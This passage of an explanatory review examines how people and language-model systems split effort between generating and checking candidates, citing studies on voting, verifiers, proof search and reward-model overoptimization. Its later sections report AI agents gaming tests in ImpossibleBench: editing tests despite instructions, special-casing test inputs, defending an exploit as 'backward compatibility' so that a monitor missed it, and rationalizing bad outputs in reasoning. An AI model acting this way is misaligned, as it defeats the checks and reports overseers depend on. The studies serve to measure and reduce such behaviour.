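Even so, Raab and colleagues conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, and they report no significant effects when they analyzed the change in quality. This is hard to reconcile with the averages, which suggest that the extra time helped. Scrutiny may not explain all of the improvement, because players also seem to have thought of new moves in the last four minutes. They listed an average of 1.89 alternatives per position under time pressure and 0.53 without it.

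Experts' ratings of the first four moves that players in this group listed did not differ significantly, so the first idea had no reliable advantage. Raab and colleagues were repeating an earlier experiment with 34 players, including grandmasters, in which quality fell from the first move to the third. In that experiment, the strongest players chose equally good moves with and without time pressure, while the others chose better moves when they had more time. The researchers conclude that the first idea becomes a reliable guide only at a high level of skill.

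They had also expected stronger players to list fewer candidates, but stronger players listed more. In the two tactical positions, the correlation between a player's rating and the number of moves they listed ranged from 0.25 to 0.46, depending on the position and the rating system. Strong players may settle on their first idea more often because it is better, but they can evidently think of alternatives.

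All the players followed the same timetable, so the experiment can't show how they should have divided their five minutes. Testing that would require comparing players who spend the last four minutes looking for new moves with players who spend them analyzing the moves they have. Results from different fields are also difficult to combine. Kalis and colleagues point out that researchers have counted very different things as options, including chess moves, ways of throwing a basketball and a police officer's thought that a suspect might have a gun.

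### When a longer list helps

Even if later ideas are worse on average, one of them may be the best. Suppose one person lists three options with ratings of 6, 5 and 4, while another lists six with ratings of 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2. The longer list has a lower average rating, 4 instead of 5, but its best option is better. If each person chooses their best option with the same probability and otherwise picks at random from the rest, the longer list leads to a better choice on average when that probability is above about 52 percent.

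Del Missier and colleagues found signs of both effects among their students. Two judges rated how useful each option would be. Students who listed more options tended to have a better best option in the charity and energy problems, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.31, but the correlation was only 0.05 in the parking problem. In the parking and charity problems, longer lists also had a slightly lower average quality after the researchers accounted for the best option.

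The two effects nearly canceled out. The correlation between the number of options and the quality of the student's choice was −0.01 for parking, 0.08 for the charity and 0.14 for energy, none of them significant. Students didn't always recognize their best idea, or at least didn't always agree with the judges about it. The quality of the best option on a student's list correlated at only 0.21 to 0.36 with the quality of the option they chose. Better scrutiny might therefore have made the longer lists more useful. But every student had six minutes and was told to list as many options as possible, so the study compares more fluent people with less fluent ones and doesn't test what happens when the same person spends longer generating options.

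It also does not test whether people would choose an exploitative solution. The judges' ratings were meant to reflect how well an idea would solve the problem, and students gained nothing from an idea that only looked good to the judges. The apricot and chess tasks do not have a flawed objective to exploit either. A good apricot counts toward the score because it is what the buyer wants, and a strong chess move helps a player win.

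More time doesn't always help people find the options they've missed. Del Missier and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people had to solve a campus parking problem or find housing for a friend with little money. They usually thought of some good options but missed many others, even when the researchers gave them ample time or rewarded them for the number or quality of their ideas. People who run out of ideas may therefore gain little from more time to think of them, even when a better option exists and they have good reason to look for it.

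## Experiments with language models: how computation is divided

A language model can attempt the same question hundreds of times without remembering its earlier attempts. Researchers can therefore control how much it writes and how much it checks far more precisely than with people. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and the number of tokens a given model writes is a good measure of the computation it uses.

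### Checking against voting

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two ways of spending a fixed budget. In majority voting, the model writes many solutions and returns the most common answer. In verification, it writes fewer solutions and then several checks of each, every one ending in a yes or no. It returns the solution with the best average verdict. With S solutions, V checks of each, and checks that are λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

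C = S(1 + λV).

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 128 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. The researchers trained a copy of the model to imitate checks written by a stronger model, GPT-4o. These checks could be twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2, and eight solutions with 32 checks each used as much compute as 520 unchecked solutions.

At equal compute, voting is better than verification over most of the range. Verification needed 8 times the compute to match voting and 128 times to gain 3.8 percent. It looks efficient only if we ignore the compute used for checking, because with 32 checks per solution it needs a quarter as many solutions to match voting. Voting stops improving at about 128 solutions, so an agent with a much larger compute budget has to use the rest for something else.

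| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Compute for the gain shown | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | nearly double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Checking helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, it raised the number of problems solved by up to 30 percent over voting, and on AIME, a more difficult competition, it nearly doubled the success rate. Separate checks even improved the results of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model whose solutions already contain some checking because it was trained to think at length before it answers.

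The quality of the checks also matters, as the trained checker needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy. Singhi and colleagues suggest that verification may become worthwhile at smaller compute budgets as models get better at it. The models they tested are well behind today's, so the multiples in the table are a poor guide to current systems.

### Two ways of counting

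Singhi and colleagues also studied how best to divide a growing compute budget, C, between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. They conclude that the number of solutions should increase faster than the number of checks per solution.

This seems to say that a larger budget favors generation, but 0.39 is the exponent for checks *per solution*. The total number of checks is S × V, which grows as C^0.96, almost as fast as the budget itself. The share of compute that goes to writing solutions is

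S / [S(1 + λV)] = 1/(1 + λV).

The number of solutions cancels out. Generation's share therefore falls whenever the number of checks per solution rises, however fast the number of solutions grows. Suppose an agent starts with eight solutions and four checks of each, with λ equal to 2, and its budget then becomes 16 times as large:

| | Original budget | 16 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 8 | 39 |
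| Checks per solution | 4 | 12 |
| Total checks | 32 | about 460 |
| Share of compute spent on solutions | 11% | 4% |

The agent has 4.9 times as many solutions and only 2.9 times as many checks on each, yet over 95 percent of the added compute goes to checking. A policy can therefore increase the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution and still spend most of the extra compute on checks. The square-root rule from the theory of sampling also spends most of the extra compute on checks, and its two exponents, both one-half, are fairly close to the agent's.

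The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. Both models should also write more solutions and check each one more often as the budget grows, so generation's share falls for them as well. However, the fits only cover up to 128 solutions and 128 checks of each. The exponents for Llama-3.3-70B add up to 1.12, and that trend can't continue for long because the checks would eventually need more computation than the whole budget.

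### Comparing candidates with each other

Voting fails when the right answer is rare, and generating more solutions doesn't help. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each solution 50 times. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution passed 98 percent of its checks, while the solutions that gave 1 passed at most 36 percent of theirs.

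Across four tests, checking did better than voting over the same 200 solutions:

| Test | One solution | Voting over 200 | Checking 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

The two methods used different amounts of compute, since checking 200 solutions 50 times each takes 10,000 checks. But Zhao and colleagues report that on AIME, voting over 10,000 solutions was no more accurate than voting over 50. If a check takes about as much compute as a solution, checking was still more accurate on AIME at roughly equal compute. Each result in the table comes from a single run.

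The AIME problem also shows that voting is partly a form of scrutiny. The 200 solutions contained only 15 different answers, so the other 185 only added votes to answers the model had already found. Comparing voting with checking therefore largely means comparing two ways of scrutinizing answers, and voting is the weaker one when the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

Zhao and colleagues found that comparing solutions helps to locate errors. Language models often overlook a mistake when they read one solution by itself, but do better when told where to look. If two solutions diverge at the fourth step, at least one probably goes wrong there. When several solutions score within five percentage points of the best, the system compares them in pairs and returns the one that wins most often. Rewriting a loose chain of reasoning as a structured proof before checking it also helps.

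Generating more solutions can even make the checking more accurate. Zhao and colleagues looked at questions where at least one of the model's solutions had the right answer. With 50 checks per solution, the system chose a right answer more often as the number of solutions grew, although it had more wrong ones to reject. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also rigorously written, which makes it easier to recognize. The total number of checks grew with the pool, so the improvement also required more checking.

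### How often to check

A program can also check a solution before it is finished. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied how many steps a model writes between checks. At each check, a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the program continues from the best few. Checking after every step gives the standard method called beam search, while checking only finished solutions gives best-of-N.

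The best interval between checks depended on the model that wrote the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is strong at mathematics, did best on a set of 500 MATH problems when the verifier checked every third step. It reached about 88 percent accuracy with a quarter of the compute it needed to reach 87.5 percent when the verifier checked every step. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model without special training in mathematics, did best with a check after every step. Longer intervals generally performed better relative to shorter ones as the compute budget grew.

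Frequent checks are often redundant. In more than half of the cases Chen and colleagues measured, the verifier's score changed by less than 1 percent of its range over two steps. At large budgets, using a larger verifier less often worked better than using a smaller one after every step. An agent that checks less often may therefore scrutinize its work more effectively.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) describes a program that sets, at each step, how many possible next steps to check with a compute-intensive verifier. The program first discards those that break an explicit rule, such as using an undefined symbol. It then ranks the rest by a learned score that takes little compute and sends only the top few to the verifier. Qu reports higher accuracy on MATH than voting, best-of-N or beam search, with 44 percent fewer calls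 to the verifier.

Qu argues that the program should check more candidates when their scores are close, but the method's formula assigns more checks when the scores are further apart, unless its scaling constant is negative. The argument is more convincing than the formula, because in the theory of metareasoning a check is worth most when it can change which candidate leads.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) presents a policy that chooses at each step whether to generate more candidates or verify an existing one. The policy ranks candidates using a score that takes little computation. The paper assumes that the verifier is reliable but takes a lot of computation, like a full set of hidden tests for a computer program. Checking the same candidate twice is then pointless, so the policy has to compare the chance that its next-ranked candidate passes with the chance of finding a better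 one.

### When extra checks are worth buying

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used collections of existing answers to test several rules for dividing a budget. In one test, Llama-3.1-70B had written the answers, and eight other language models had judged them. Each call to a judge counted as much toward the budget as writing an answer. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell short of the best split in hindsight, averaged over budgets from 16 to 1,024. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

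| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Iyengar's planner, SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Extra judging did not help on the mathematics problems. About a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges mostly repeated the mistake. Replacing one judge's decision with a vote of nine calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51 to 53 percent. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes varied more, and a vote of nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

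The benefit of extra checks on GPQA also grew with the number of answers. Nine calls instead of one raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points with four answers, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

Checking can lower the success rate when a model has only one candidate. In a test on software repairs, a model that made one attempt fixed 32.5 percent of the problems. The rate fell to 25.1 percent when a verifier could veto the attempt, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the model had no other to submit. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

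SPLIT uses a small sample of tasks with known answers to estimate how often the model is right and how often the judges make the same mistakes, then chooses the division from those estimates. On each of the seven benchmarks, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best split. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test. The adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' exponents lost 12 points in one test, but mainly because it picked a model that used too much of the small budgets, so the loss is weak evidence about the exponents themselves.

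Sometimes the best use of a verifier is to have it answer the question itself, rather than to add more candidates or more checks. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that on one test of reasoning about videos, a verifier did better this way than by choosing among another model's answers. On a different test, the majority vote beat the verifier's own answers. The comparison did not use equal numbers of tokens, but the verifier did not have to read all the candidates when it worked alone.

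### Systems that write and check proofs

Proof-writing systems have some of the largest published budgets for both generation and scrutiny. A proof can reach a true conclusion and still contain a gap, so comparing final answers isn't enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts each hard problem with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. For each of the 64 highest-scoring proofs, it selects eight checks, preferring those that found faults, and writes a revised proof in response to each, which makes 512 new proofs per round. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

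This system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for high-school students. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the same procedure with 128 initial proofs and up to eight rounds.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that scored 30 of 42 points in the 2026 olympiad, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Three versions of the same model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote 128 proofs each. Two of them then each checked every proof eight times. If no proof passed all 16 checks, the system revised up to 16 of the best, writing 192 new proofs per round. At the end, it scored each finalist another 48 times.

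| System | First-round proofs | Checks per proof | First-round checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 128 | 64 | 8,192 |
| Nemotron at IMO 2026 | 384 | 16 | 6,144 |

Checking accounts for 94 to 98 percent of the calls in the first round, but its share of the computation is smaller because a check is much shorter than a proof attempt. On Moshkov and colleagues' 30 practice problems, writing the first 384 proofs used about 89 million tokens per problem. At the olympiad, the three problems that the system finished in the first round used 218 to 253 million tokens each, including the checks.

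If attempts at the practice problems and the olympiad problems were about equally long, writing proofs took 35 to 41 percent of the tokens, and a check was about a tenth as long as an attempt. Singhi and colleagues' formula gives a similar share for 16 checks per proof, 1/(1 + 0.1 × 16), or 38 percent. With 64 checks of that length per proof, writing would still take 14 percent of the tokens. The estimate is rough because the practice problems may have needed longer attempts.

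Moshkov and colleagues also compared different ways of using about the same number of tokens on new proofs. Doubling the attempts by one version of the model from 128 to 256 raised its score on the practice problems from 135 to 139 points. Keeping the original 128 attempts and adding 64 by a differently trained version raised the score to 159 with slightly fewer tokens. The second version helped more because it could solve problems that the first kept missing.

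The system's strict standard for accepting a proof also leads to more rounds of writing, in exchange for fewer false acceptances. On a sample of 300 proofs, the rule that all 16 checks must succeed accepted only 1 percent of the proofs that a jury of other language models rated wrong, but rejected 81 percent of those the jury rated correct. Moshkov and colleagues accept this because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one only delays it, since the proof stays in the pool and may still be submitted.

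In the olympiad, the system found all six proofs that it submitted within the first 707 million tokens. It had used 2.31 billion by the deadline, and the additional tokens added nothing to its submission. After the contest, it continued working on one unsolved problem for another 610 million tokens and produced a better proof, which independent mathematicians gave 4 of 7 points, up from 1 for the original. An agent that stopped when its results leveled off would have avoided most of this computation but missed the later improvement.

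### When a model divides its own effort

In all these systems, a designer decides when the model writes and when it checks. A reasoning model does both in one long text, called a trace. Singhi and colleagues note that nobody can directly control how much of the trace goes to finding a solution and how much to verifying it.

A model can use too much of its computation on generating options or too much on scrutinizing them. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) points out that a model may use most of its tokens to find a good idea and then leave the proof unfinished. It therefore divides the work into separate stages for solving, checking and revising, each with its own token budget.

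Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The same model could repair a proof when it received outside criticism. A model's check of its own work can therefore be much less useful than a separate check that uses the same number of tokens.

They trained the model to assess itself more honestly with the reward

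0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its reasons).

During training, a worthless proof receives a reward of 0 if the model rates it perfect, and 0.24 if the model rates it as a failure and identifies its real faults. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. After this training, repeated self-checking and revision improved the model's proofs, and the proofs it rated highest were better than its average. The system still used 64 checks per proof for the hardest problems. Moshkov and colleagues dropped the reward for self-assessment when training one version of their model, and relied on separate checks to judge its proofs.

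### Reading the traces

Researchers can measure how a reasoning model divides its computation between generation and scrutiny by marking every place where the trace states a possible answer. The text before the first answer is mostly generation. Later text is scrutiny if it returns to that answer, and generation if it develops another. Researchers can then count the tokens in each category and compare successive answers to see how often the later text changed the answer.

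*First Try Matters* (2025) found that reflection after a first answer mostly confirms that answer. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that models often switch to a new approach too soon. These findings are compatible, because a model can abandon promising ideas before it has an answer and then spend too long confirming the one it reaches.

Reflection can be worthwhile even when it has a high rate of confirmation. A perfect test of a bracket with a 2 percent risk of failure confirms the engineer's choice 98 percent of the time, but it may still be worth running. The value of reflection depends on how many errors it fixes and what else the model could have done with the tokens.

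Suppose a model answers 100 questions, using an average of 6,000 tokens to reach its first answer and 4,000 to reflect on it. If reflection corrects three wrong answers and makes one right answer wrong, it adds two right answers overall and uses 400,000 tokens. Those tokens would be enough for a fresh attempt at 66 of the questions. Whether that would be better depends on how often a second attempt succeeds where the first failed, and on whether the model can select the correct answer when the two attempts disagree.

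Switching between approaches is similarly hard to judge from the trace alone, because an approach the model dropped after a few lines may have been promising or hopeless. To find out, researchers have to make the model continue with it and compare the results with those it gets when it switches.

The words in a trace can also misrepresent what the computation did. A model may write "let me check this" and then restate its argument without testing any of it. It may also detect an error without writing that it is checking. Arike and colleagues, in *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), classify several ways a model's reasoning can be hidden from a reader. Howe and Carroll, in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), found that training by reward can lead a model to rationalize a bad output in its written reasoning, and that this reasoning can mislead other models acting as judges.

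A reasoning trace reliably shows how many tokens a model used, but it is weaker evidence of what they were for. Experiments that change the reasoning provide better evidence. For example, researchers can stop a model at its first answer and measure how much accuracy it loses. If accuracy doesn't fall, the remaining text did not improve accuracy on those questions, whatever it appeared to be doing.

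### Teaching models the price of thinking

Some researchers have trained models to weigh the benefit of more reasoning against the computation it requires. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* rewards a model for reasoning that makes the right answer more likely and penalizes it for unnecessary reasoning. The model generates many examples, and the researchers train it further on those that score well. This reduced token use by 20 to 37 percent across several models and tests while maintaining performance.

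*Learning When to Plan* applies a similar idea to agents that act over many steps in Crafter, a simple survival game. Agents that learned to plan only at some steps did better than those that planned at every step or never planned. Planning too often wasted computation and could make the agents play worse.

These experiments show that models can learn to think less when further thinking isn't worthwhile. They don't show whether the models produced fewer new ideas or did fewer checks. A penalty on total length applies equally to both, so a model could learn to skip useful checks if they seldom changed an answer during training. That would be a problem if the model later had to make decisions where a rare mistake could do great harm.

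### Difficulty is not stakes

None of these experiments varied the stakes. Benchmarks usually give equal credit for right answers to hard and easy questions. Difficulty affects how likely another solution or check is to help, while stakes affect how much that help is worth. The two can differ, since an error in an easy drug dose calculation could kill a patient, while failing to solve a hard puzzle may have no consequences.

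The results still suggest that uniformly higher stakes should increase the share of compute spent on scrutiny in similar tasks. Multiplying every payoff justifies a larger compute budget, and in Singhi and colleagues' tests, the best use of compute shifted as budgets grew, first from voting to checking solutions, and then to checking each solution more times.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a right answer must be worth to justify the extra compute. Voting on MATH leveled off at about 128 solutions, and the 3.8 percent gain took 128 times that compute, equivalent to roughly 16,000 more solutions. If the gain is in percentage points, the whole increase in compute pays for itself only when a right answer is worth about 430,000 times the cost of writing one solution, or about $43 at a hundredth of a cent per solution. The checks would therefore be worth paying for if a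 company were about to manufacture a part from the answer, but a vote is enough for a homework problem.

This calculation treats a wrong answer as no worse than a blank one, as most of these benchmarks do. If a wrong answer could destroy the part or injure someone, a check would also help by leading the agent to submit nothing when it has no good answer. Iyengar's tests count submitting nothing as a failure, so a verifier that correctly rejects every candidate gets no credit for preventing a mistake.

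## Tests and records of exploitative solutions

An accuracy test can't detect exploitative solutions if it grades answers by the same flawed standard the agent used to choose them. Researchers who want to count exploits therefore need two scores for each candidate: a proxy score, which the agent selects for, and a true score, which comes from a standard closer to the intended goal, such as a longer set of tests, a person's judgment or a much larger reward model. If the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls, the agent is probably choosing candidates that score well because of the proxy's flaws.

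### More candidates for a reward model

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They couldn't afford as many human judgments as they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then had the smaller models choose the best of N answers and recorded the large model's score for each winner.

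The proxy score kept rising with N, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Measured from the score of an average answer, it followed

true score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Here d measures how far the selected answers are from the language model's usual answers, α sets the initial gain, and β sets the later decline. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed it with N up to 60,000.

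The true score declines gradually because d grows very slowly with N. If the score peaks at 100 candidates, the formula gives 92 percent of the peak gain at 1,000 candidates, 74 percent at 10,000 and 56 percent at 60,000. The gain falls to zero at about five million candidates.

The decline was smaller when the reward model was larger or had more training data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same as a smaller model's. In these tests, overoptimization depended more on the reward model than on the language model.

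Independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the rise in the true score. Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection favors answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so adding candidates does no harm. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, adding noise to a quarter of the labels in some runs, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. As the number of candidates grew, the true score rose and then fell in some runs and fell from the start in others.

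*From Curiosity to Caution* reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose and then fell as N grew. The true score is whether the answer is right, so the result doesn't depend on a second reward model. With the paper's pessimistic method, accuracy kept improving.

### How much data a reward model needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the benefit of selection depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their mathematical model, the true scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The training data contains M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain from selection can't exceed

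σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K limits how far selection can move from the language model's usual answers. For best-of-N, K is the same quantity as d² in Gao and colleagues' formula.

If p is 0.01 and there are 10,000 comparisons, the limit on the gain stops rising at about 550 candidates, where it is 3.3σ. With a million comparisons, it stops rising at about 54,000 candidates, where it is 4.5σ. A hundred times as much data raises the maximum number of candidates worth considering about a hundredfold, but it raises the limit on the gain by only 37 percent.

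Extra candidates do no harm in this model if the scorer estimates each answer's true score correctly from the data, which means giving an average score to any answer it has no information about. A trained reward model isn't guaranteed to do this and may give an unfamiliar answer a high score.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its comparisons. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score that each reward model achieved at any N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward models, a formula based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak. A formula based on ln M explained 99.0 percent, not a statistically significant difference, and one based on √M explained only 80 percent.

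The comparisons come from the true standard, so collecting more of them is a form of scrutiny that can correct the objective. Collecting more comparisons raised the peak, but with sharply diminishing returns. Neither this experiment nor Gao and colleagues' could detect answers that both the large and small reward models overrated.

### More attempts at passing a test

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that keep generating solutions until one passes a set of tests. Their main benchmark was HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks. They accepted solutions that passed its original tests, then used a much longer set of tests to check whether those solutions were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote code that also turned decimals into whole numbers, and the code passed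 the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the more often its accepted solutions were wrong, which limits how much additional attempts can help. If 85 percent of a weak model's accepted solutions are correct and a strong model is correct 90 percent of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy by making more attempts.

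The share of accepted solutions that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, even though each new attempt at a task has the same chance of being wrong as the last. This happened because models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a wrong solution is more likely to pass than a correct one.

Suppose a model has 100 tasks. On 80 of them, each attempt has a 90 percent chance of being correct and otherwise fails the tests. On the other 20, each attempt has a 2 percent chance of being correct and an 8 percent chance of being wrong but passing. A correct solution is worth 1, and a wrong one that passes is worth -4.

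| Attempts allowed per task | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.4 | 1.6 | 2% | 66 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 3.0 | 4% | 68 |
| 5 | 81.6 | 6.6 | 7% | 55 |
| 100 | 84.0 | 16.0 | 16% | 20 |

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. When a wrong solution lost four times as much as a correct one gained, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even with free computation. When the loss was large enough, it was best not to attempt the tasks. The share of wrong solutions rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

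A larger possible loss can therefore be a reason to generate fewer candidates when the test is weak and nobody can improve it. But a program whose only objective is to pass the test will not stop early by itself, so someone who knows about the hidden bugs has to set the limit.

More attempts don't always change how often a test is misleading. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual grading of mathematical solutions. Automatic grading accepted some solutions that people rejected, and this gap persisted across different numbers of attempts. It was wider for general-purpose models than for math-specialized models, and wider on harder problems.

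### Repeating a check or changing it

Rerunning HumanEval's original tests normally gives the same verdict, so it can't expose the decimal bug. The longer tests catch it because they include decimals. Repetition can help when verdicts vary. In Iyengar's experiments with language-model judges, for example, it helped on science questions but not on mathematics.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides a clearer way to count exploits. The researchers changed the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. One task asks for a function that counts certain integers in a range. The correct count for one range is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions, so an agent that passes the altered tests has almost certainly cheated.

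ImpossibleBench has 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software projects, and 103 based on LiveCodeBench, which has shorter programming puzzles. Each task has one version with a single wrong expected result and another with two contradictory requirements. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of those with a single wrong result and 54 percent of those with contradictory requirements. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a single wrong result.

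Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the required result, or that counted its own calls and behaved differently the second time. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

The researchers then had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, read records of the agents' work and look for cheating. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the exploits on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent, and Opus 4, the better monitor, caught 57 to 65 percent.

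One exploit that Claude Opus 4 missed came from a closely related model, Claude Opus 4.1. The task was to make a program use new names for two settings, but the altered test required an old name to take priority. Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed this test and defended it as "backward compatibility," and Opus 4 accepted the explanation. A single case can't show whether models are more lenient toward closely related models. But monitors that rely on an agent's explanation can share its mistake. A test of which setting the program uses would avoid that reliance.

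A separate check can find flaws that a model misses in its own work, as in Shao and colleagues' tests, but separate calls to the same model are not fully independent. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write both programs and the rules for scoring them, and they warn that relying on one underlying model can reinforce shared biases.

### Attempts, tools and instructions

Zhong and colleagues also compared agents that could submit only once with agents that could submit several times and see which tests had failed. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the success rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory requirements from 33 to 38 percent.

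Each extra submission lets an agent try another candidate and check it against the same score. No honest solution can pass the altered tasks, so the cheating rate on them overstates the risk in ordinary work. If 50 tasks in 1,000 had contradictory tests, allowing more submissions at these rates would produce about 28 more successes on the sound tasks and two or three more exploits on the faulty ones. Some of those successes might also be exploits, because the researchers found cheating on the original tasks too.

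More tools had a similar effect. Agents with a text editor and other tools solved more SWE-bench tasks than agents with a minimal setup, and they also cheated on more. On LiveCodeBench, most models cheated more with the fuller setup, even when they solved fewer of the original tasks. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models cheat more readily in such setups because developers train them mostly with tools.

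Agents cheated more often on the altered versions of tasks that were originally easy than on those that were originally hard. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a cheating agent must first understand the code, which takes longer on a hard task. If so, agents with small budgets might cheat less on hard tasks because they don't get far enough to find an exploit.

A direct test of whether longer reasoning increases cheating would vary how much the same model reasons on the same tasks. Zhong and colleagues kept reasoning at a medium setting or a limit of 4,096 tokens, so their results don't answer this question. Comparing models doesn't answer it either. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

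Stricter instructions reduced cheating. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, both cheated more than 85 percent of the time under loose instructions. The strictest instructions told the models to examine the tests critically and, if they found a flaw, to stop and explain it. Under these instructions, GPT-5 cheated 1 percent of the time and o3 cheated 33 percent of the time. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated 66 percent of the time with looser instructions and 54 percent with strict ones.

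The strict instructions asked the agent to compare the tests with the task's intended purpose, which is a different kind of scrutiny from rerunning them. The instructions also told the agent to stop rather than tailor its code to a faulty test, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra scrutiny.

Letting agents end a task by asking for human intervention also reduced cheating. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Adding an option can therefore reduce exploitation if it gives the agent an honest way to end a task it can't complete.

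Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. An agent that can't see a flawed test has trouble designing an exploit for it and confirming that the exploit works. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks, though they could still write code that recognized a test and returned the required result.

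### Automated discovery

In automated discovery systems such as AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, a language model writes many new versions of a program, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the search builds on the versions that score well. A flaw in the evaluator can therefore affect later generations as well as the final choice.

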